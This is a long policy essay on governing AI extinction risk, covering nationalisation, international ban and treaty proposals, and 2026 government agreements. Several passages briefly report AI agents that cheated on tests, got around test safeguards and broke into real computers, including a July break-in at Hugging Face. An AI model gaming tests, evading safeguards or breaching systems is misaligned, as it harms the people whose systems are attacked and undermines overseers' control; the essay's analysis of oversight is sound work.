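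Other proposals try to avoid choosing between a private company and a national project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a company lacks the legitimacy to make decisions for all humanity, and that a national project could undermine democracy. It proposes a partnership between allied governments and companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) studies a project shared between governments, but presents the work as unfinished.

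In 2026 the argument entered ordinary politics. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says every major new technology provokes demands for state control. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. Many readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies with public money, so he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) to say he meant seizing them.

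A minority stake would give the government income and some influence, but wouldn't by itself improve a company's security or let officials halt a training run. Nationalisation would let them do so, but would also bring the risks of a coup that Forethought describes. Ackerman himself objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and public ownership could bring the two even closer.

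### The accidents of 2026 happened at companies

At least six loss-of-control incidents are known from 2026, all involving agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. No government laboratory has reported a similar incident. Governments may be more careful, but there are two other possible explanations.

Companies run most of the world's frontier agents, so most accidents would happen at companies even if governments were equally careless. If government laboratories ran one-twentieth of these agents and had accidents at the same rate as companies, the chance that six incidents in a row would all happen at companies would be about 74%. It would be about 55% if government laboratories were twice as accident-prone, and about 8% if they were ten times as accident-prone. The one-twentieth share is an assumption, but six incidents are clearly too few to show that governments are safer.

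The calculation also assumes that the public would hear about a government accident, but it might not if the agents ran on a classified network. After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, residents waited 13 years for an official admission.

Even so, the incidents weaken the claim that state control is the main source of danger. No military had ordered them, and no official had waived a rule. OpenAI's agents cheated because of how the company had trained them and set up the test. A government that used the same methods would probably get similar agents, unless it was more patient or took better precautions. The incidents also support part of Aschenbrenner's case, because they show that leading companies can fail at basic security.

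### Do experts blame states?

Most expert warnings of extinction don't single out governments. The 2023 statement doesn't mention any government or company. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose warnings caused alarm in September 2026, were talking about the industry they worked in. The loss-of-control argument depends on how capable an AI is and what goals it pursues, so it applies whoever owns the AI.

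The experts who come closest to blaming states are worried about tyranny. Forethought names heads of state and military officials among the most likely leaders of an AI coup, but also the heads of AI projects, who today mostly run companies. Kokotajlo calls training AGI in secret "unsafe and unethical", but his first recommendation is that company chief executives say so publicly and promise not to do it.

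"Unethical state research" is mainly a phrase from public debate, and AI researchers have no agreed definition of it. It also combines two problems, the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. A police force that uses AI to track dissidents is acting unethically but hardly changes the risk of extinction. A conscientious laboratory could follow every ethical rule and still lose control of an AI because nobody knew how to check it. A ban on unethical research would stop the police force but might not affect the laboratory.

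## What international rules have experts asked for?

Most experts who warn of extinction from AI want rules that cover every country and take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence. If one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a strict national law would protect a country only from systems built within its borders, and nobody would survive to claim compensation. The experts' proposals range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to shared standards for testing AI.

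### From one failure to a global rule

ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence built anywhere could cause human extinction, so governments must work together to stop anyone from building it. A country that paused alone would gain little time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

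National rules would still help. Suppose ten countries each have a project with an independent 2% chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. If five of the countries made their projects perfectly safe, it would fall to about 10%. But the careful countries would still face that 10% risk, and it would rise if reckless projects hired the researchers whom careful ones had laid off. An international rule may not need to cover every country at first. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest models, so an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the immediate danger.

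The rule would have to work better than earlier treaties have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, counts as a success even though it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be too many for a ban on superintelligence.

All of this depends on the premise that one failure could be fatal and irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep control of it. If AI accidents stay local, it helps to have different rules in different countries, because governments can compare the results and a bad rule does little harm elsewhere, unlike a bad global rule. Scher and colleagues reply that AI may help people make weapons that are much easier to use than to defend against, such as engineered pathogens.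 Even where defences eventually work, attackers might have a head start.

An authority strong enough to restrain every government could itself become a danger. It would know where the world's AI chips are, who works on advanced AI and what they are training. If one faction took control of it, other countries might be unable to resist, and a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe too. Scher and colleagues admit that rulers could abuse the monitoring they propose, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

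That answer assumes somebody could control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible with current methods. A better defense of their plan would be that their authority would supervise chips and researchers but have no superintelligence to rule with. A global body that built the most advanced AI itself, as some people have proposed, would be far more dangerous if someone captured it.

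### A prohibition with two conditions

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025 that scientists and public figures, from Hinton to Steve Bannon, had called for a ban. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, organised the appeal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

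Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the prohibition was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The prohibition could still last indefinitely, because lifting it would require a scientific consensus, and experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun still disagree about whether the danger is real. The statement doesn't specify who would judge when scientists have reached a consensus, which countries' publics must agree, or who would enforce the ban. It doesn't exempt armies or mention them at all.

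Along with the statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes further than the poll, because the 95% presumably included people who wanted only mild regulation and people who weren't sure. The 64% is the better measure of support for a ban.

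In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, calls on governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A government that agreed would still have to decide what counts as developing superintelligence. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a company could always claim that its next model would fall short of superintelligence.

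### A treaty with numbers

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty deals with this problem by limiting the steps that lead to superintelligence, which makes it stricter in practice than the statement. It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The largest training runs today use more than 100 times the upper limit. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about three times that limit. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

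Owners would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored building. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

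Limits on compute would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would produce a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup>, and nobody would monitor training that used less than 10<sup>22</sup>. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

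The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft and gives the same reason for restricting research, but takes no position on which research to restrict.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto any decision. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that had never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

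The draft explicitly binds governments. Each member would promise to stay within the limits itself and to stop its companies from exceeding them. The same limits would apply to armies and spy agencies, though their data centres could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. As a first stage, they suggest that the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) preceded their draft and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

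### Red lines with Chinese and Western support

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, is less specific. It urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they thought most of the former heads of state who signed would have refused if it were included. The text instead warns that meaningful human control will become harder to keep.

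The signatories did not endorse any particular red line, but the organisers suggested some examples. Governments could forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons. They could also ban weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human permission, and AI that people cannot shut down immediately. The weapons rules would directly bind armies. The signatories did call for all "advanced AI providers" to be accountable to shared limits, but a secret government laboratory that supplies nobody else might not count as a provider.

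The call's Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a public policy specialist at Tsinghua. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, is among the organisations that support the call. It wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and could probably pursue that plan under the suggested rule on self-improvement, because the rule applies only to AI acting without permission.

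Chinese and Western scientists had made similar demands before. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and others proposed five red lines, under which no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its developers. Two months later Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang, Xue and others wrote in *Science* that governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable models and, if necessary, halt their development.

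These statements are evidence against the claim that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI. They are weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, though several Chinese signatories work at state universities or institutes and probably would not have signed something the government strongly opposed.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has since called for agreed red lines on AI and warned that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

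### Licences, liability and closed markets

Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, makes four demands that countries could meet without a treaty. Anthony Aguirre is the president of the Future of Life Institute, and he wants every country to:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it
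- hold companies liable for harm, with criminal penalties for executives if the harm is significant
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement
- shut companies that can't meet basic safety requirements out of its market

Liability can't deter companies from causing human extinction, because the damages would far exceed what any company could pay. If a court valued each life at $1 million, a company that killed eight billion people would owe $8,000 trillion, or 4,000 times the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought for its share sale. The threat of criminal charges can't deter extinction either, because no prosecutor would be alive to bring them. But liability for smaller accidents, such as the July break-in, could make companies more careful before they build anything that could cause a large one.

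The fourth demand would give some influence to countries with no frontier companies. The European Union or India could close its market to a company without needing permission from Washington or Beijing. The company would lose sales, but it could still build the model and use it internally. Aguirre directs his demands at companies. Three of the four are hard to apply to a government laboratory, which has no shareholders to sue and may have nothing to sell.

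### Borrowing from nuclear and health bodies

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both also signed the red lines call.

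Existing global bodies differ in how they treat armies. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids every member's army to have chemical weapons, and inspectors have checked the destruction of declared stockpiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making them, while the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have kept theirs. The World Health Organization collects reports of outbreaks and gives advice, but can't enter a laboratory without permission. An AI agency on the chemical model would bind military research everywhere. One on the nuclear model might exempt the countries that are already ahead, and one on the health model wouldn't bind any army.

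Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objects that governments created the nuclear bodies in response to a danger they could see and measure. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon did, while the danger from AI is disputed. Earlier that year, The Elders' *Elders urge global co-operation* had quoted Robinson, then chair of that group of former leaders, as saying that the world was at a turning point "comparable to the advent of the nuclear age in 1945". The difference Chatham House describes helps explain why governments have been slow to act, but it doesn't show that waiting is safe. If the first superintelligence escaped human control, people might not get a chance to write rules afterwards.

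### What the company heads asked for

Altman and Amodei made milder requests when they addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. He also called for ways to verify what models can do and for common standards on testing, misuse and loss of control, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report.

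Neither Altman nor Amodei is reported to have asked for a limit on how capable AI may become, though Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Governments would have to decide who enforces the standards. The rule on biological weapons would apply to armies, but the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to have such weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and Amodei's request for verification is about AI models rather than weapons laboratories.

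Altman once supported something stronger. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* lists him among the advocates of a body like the IAEA, while Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, preferred one like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman's later, smaller request may reflect commercial interest, his sense of what governments would accept, or both, since Trump had rejected global regulation of AI the day before.

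Both men told the council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News noted that each company had released new models in the week since the two men first called for companies to "pace the frontier". Nine days before the session, Türk wrote that companies' voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported.

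The table compares the six proposals.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Who would enforce it | Government and military research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | no superintelligence until both conditions hold | not stated | not mentioned |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | no training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; no research towards superintelligence | a US–China council; member states, by force if necessary | bound, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
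| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | bans that governments would choose | not settled | depends on the bans; examples cover weapons |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | licences, liability, a halt to recursive self-improvement, market bans | each country | not mentioned; aimed at companies |
| Robinson and Üzümcü, September 2026 | global governance like that for nuclear weapons and disease | depends on the model | depends on the model |
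| Altman and Amodei, September 2026 | common tests, incident reports, no AI-built biological weapons | not stated | the ban on biological weapons only |

Only the MIRI draft clearly covers a general AI model that an army trains in secret. The others would either leave this case to negotiators or not cover it.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a halt is that it would give up the benefits of better AI, including new medicines. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) addresses this by having countries agree in advance to stop only if AI comes close to escaping human control. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell when AI is about to become dangerous, so waiting for a warning might mean stopping too late. They would keep today's models in use and exempt things like medical technology and self-driving cars, but they accept that some benefits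 would still be lost.

Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends mostly on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 820 million expected deaths, so a halt that removed this risk entirely would save lives on balance if it lasted less than about 27 years. At the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, the limit would be about one year. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. This calculation assumes the halt works and leaves out future generations. Including them would strengthen the case for a long halt.

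Another objection is that honest countries would stop while others cheated. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the ban, and a country might gain far more from secretly building superintelligence. To detect cheating, Scher and colleagues rely on monitored chips, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and each side's own spies. They chose not to propose destroying the world's AI chips, so that people could keep using today's AI, but they acknowledge that this could let a country that openly broke the treaty move faster. They also think leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

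Countries would gain less by cheating on the milder proposals because these require them to give up less. A government that hid an accident would gain much less than one that secretly built superintelligence. But the incident reports and common tests that Altman and Amodei want would also do little to stop an openly declared project that was heading for disaster, because they require so little of countries.

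Poorer countries and newer companies may also suspect that the rules would entrench today's leaders. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. A surprise inspection would need both countries' approval, so either could block one on its own territory. Other countries could buy chips only if they joined, and would need both countries' agreement to buy the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues reply that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI today, that the council could admit other members, and that countries that join would get access to AI for permitted uses. They also argue that the United States would be giving up its lead, which is only partly true, because American companies would keep their existing models and no one could lawfully train better ones.

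China's ambassador, Fu Cong, similarly warned countries at the Security Council in September against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology. He urged them to promote open-source models, which anyone can download. Open models would spread the benefits of AI, but no authority can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies.

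## What have governments agreed, and does it bind their own research?

Governments have adopted little of what the experts asked for. By early December 2026 they had issued several joint statements about keeping AI under human control, but none limited how capable an AI system could become. The two main international texts written as binding law, a European Union regulation and a Council of Europe treaty, do not cover military work. A government that secretly trained a very capable model for its army would probably break none of these agreements.

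The first joint statements came from a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly through problems of control. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its worst risks below a limit they had set themselves. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on economic opportunity. About 60 countries, including China, signed its closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. At New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed a declaration mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. None of these texts was binding, and the last two contained less about catastrophe than the first.

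### The call of 21 September

The incidents of summer 2026 brought the subject back. On 21 September a group of governments led by Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It notes that AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real computers, and it makes three requests:

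- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI crosses set thresholds of capability.

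The official list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Aguirre counts 22 countries, while Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, writes of more than 20. Just over half of the 20 countries are European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States and China did not sign. France and Britain were not on the list that day, but it remained open to new names.

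The third request is the most ambitious and resembles the nuclear-style agency that some experts want, but the signatories asked only that countries "explore" it. A rule based on the first request, about testing models before release, would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were taking a test inside OpenAI. The rule might even have required a test of the same kind.

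The call does not mention extinction or armies. Its general principle, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", has no exception for military systems, and a government that signed it would find it hard to defend building an uncontrollable weapon. The signatories asked companies to test their models and let others inspect them, but did not promise to do either with their own models. They also asked governments to share incident reports, which could include accidents in government laboratories if governments chose to report them.

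### Guterres and Trump at the UN

Aguirre reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks, and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. He spoke of AI agents "going rogue" and of autonomous weapons becoming a military reality, so his warning covered the actions of armies as well as companies.

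Trump spoke later the same day and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. Roytburg reports that Trump compared those who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who warned about global warming. Earlier in the month, Trump had called the existential threat a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

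A secretary-general cannot make rules, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. Only the Security Council can impose rules on every UN member, and the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. American opposition therefore rules out a binding global agreement through the UN for now. Even without a veto, the Council might not restrict its members' own research. In 2004 it ordered every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, but it did not restrict the arsenals of the governments that voted for the order.

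### The Paris declaration of 9 November

France organised a Security Council session on AI in September and seven weeks later produced its own text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Governments and companies signed it together and made three main commitments.

They would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accepted responsibility according to their role, under the supervision of national authorities and with independent evaluation. They would also share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. Governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

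Developers also promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut models down "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise goes further than the September call because it covers the period before release, when the July break-in happened. But a shutdown mechanism works only on computers the developer controls, so it would not stop a copy that an agent had moved elsewhere.

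Much of the wording is loose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The text sets no penalties or deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments as signatories on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The American and Chinese governments are again absent. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are on both lists, while Google, Meta and xAI are on neither. By contrast, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in September, and Microsoft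 declined.

The official copies differ on whether to list "verification" among the matters that need immediate results. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it, while the Canadian copy leaves it out. This has little practical effect, since no version sets up inspections.

The declaration does not mention military or classified research. Only companies signed as developers, although a government laboratory that trains a model is also a developer in the ordinary sense. The promise to whistleblowers comes closest to covering state work, because governments made it and it extends to "employees and other relevant stakeholders" who report systemic risks. An engineer at a secret laboratory might benefit, but only if her government passed a law that applied there.

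### What the United States and China agreed

Two days after rejecting global control, Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington and agreed to talk about AI with him. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In both phrases, "super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general.

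China's government also announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Both sides have therefore confirmed the September agreement. But the leaders differed in emphasis. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

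Neither side has made clear when it would have to use the channel. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. That could include an AI escaping from a military network, or it could mean only attacks by criminals. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

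A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow might be a better model for the channel than the hotline some people have compared it to, which the two countries set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The agreement required each country to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Without such a duty to report one's own military accidents, a hotline is useful only if one side decides to call and the other answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

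American officials have been careful to keep the dialogue limited. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, publicly favours a leading role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. But it has not offered to open its military laboratories to such a body.

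### The promise at Shenzhen

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on some minimum guardrails, mainly about war. The details come from a television interview that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the rule. The first is that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

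The first promise would rule out a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the offensive. "Involved" is also vague, since it might mean approving every strike or only switching the system on. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

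Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower and clearer promise in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise addresses only one of RAND's three routes to a nuclear war caused by AI, since an AI could still deceive the leaders or take over the weapons.

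Bessent's account of Shenzhen is plausible because it fits what China has said before. In October 2023 the Chinese government urged all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent in researching and using military AI. But a remark in an interview gives neither side a text to hold the other to. The promise is also about using AI in war, so it does not limit what either army may train or test. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead, and earlier that week the Commerce Department had moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

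### Two European laws and their exclusions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk. A company that puts such a model on the European market must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If it doesn't, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not mention extinction, but its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that developers should consider.

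Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect national governments' powers over national security, whoever does the work for them. It also does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not its owner, so a private contractor is exempt when it builds software to find targets, but an army is generally not exempt when it uses AI to choose among applicants for an office job.

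The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry, the Act still applies to what it sells to the public. The Act would not cover a model that a ministry trained for its own secret use. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) also exempt systems made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A civilian state laboratory could therefore do a great deal of work before the Act applied.

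The Council of Europe is a separate organisation of 46 countries that deals mainly with human rights. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The United States was among the first to sign, but China has not signed. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to take effect. Unlike the AI Act, it was written mainly for governments. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose how to deal with the risks from other companies.

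Article 3 then makes three exceptions. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It mentions neither extinction nor loss of control, so it would be an indirect way to stop a dangerous experiment even without these exceptions.

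The UN's civilian work on AI has the same limit. The General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI, in March 2024, covers only AI "in the non-military domain", and governments applied the same restriction to the scientific panel that studied the July break-in. The panel can study an accident at OpenAI, but not an identical one in an army laboratory.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have a forum for military AI, but it deals only with weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 restricts arms that its members consider too cruel or indiscriminate, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Their group of experts, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted a *Rolling text* (2025) that describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

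A majority of governments at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 wanted to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the conference did not do so. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

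Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the text got weaker during the last night. Around two in the morning it still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

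The conference takes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal. If each of the 128 parties were 99% likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. In practice countries influence each other, and the opponents in Geneva included two of the strongest military powers. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under this rule their support could not override the objections.

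The conference did make some progress, because the experts are now to write the instrument itself. Their old mandate, quoted in a CCW (2025) document, was to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument". According to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this change "a significant step forward". But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

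American diplomats were resisting a mandate for binding rules in the same week that Bessent praised the promise about human involvement. These positions are compatible if the American government wants to make such promises without letting anyone enforce them.

In these talks, China has supported a ban on a very narrow category of weapons. In 2018 it proposed defining an unacceptable weapon by five features: it is lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to teach itself new functions beyond what people expected. The third and fifth come close to describing loss of control. But hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so the ban would prohibit almost nothing that armies plan to build.

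Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention. Canada and Norway did this when they led the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after the convention's members had failed to agree on a ban. This avoids the veto, but the reluctant countries then stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and since 2025 five European countries that border Russia have announced that they would leave it. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way might still influence armies by making such weapons disreputable, but it would not bind the countries with the most advanced AI. It also would not limit the training of general models, because it would apply only once somebody put a model in a weapon.

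### Older rules that do reach armies

Some law does apply to secret military research. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that studies or develops a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. China and Russia are parties to it, and the United States, which is not, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Each government carries out its own review and need not publish the result. Reviewers ask whether soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, which is a separate question from whether a model could escape during training.

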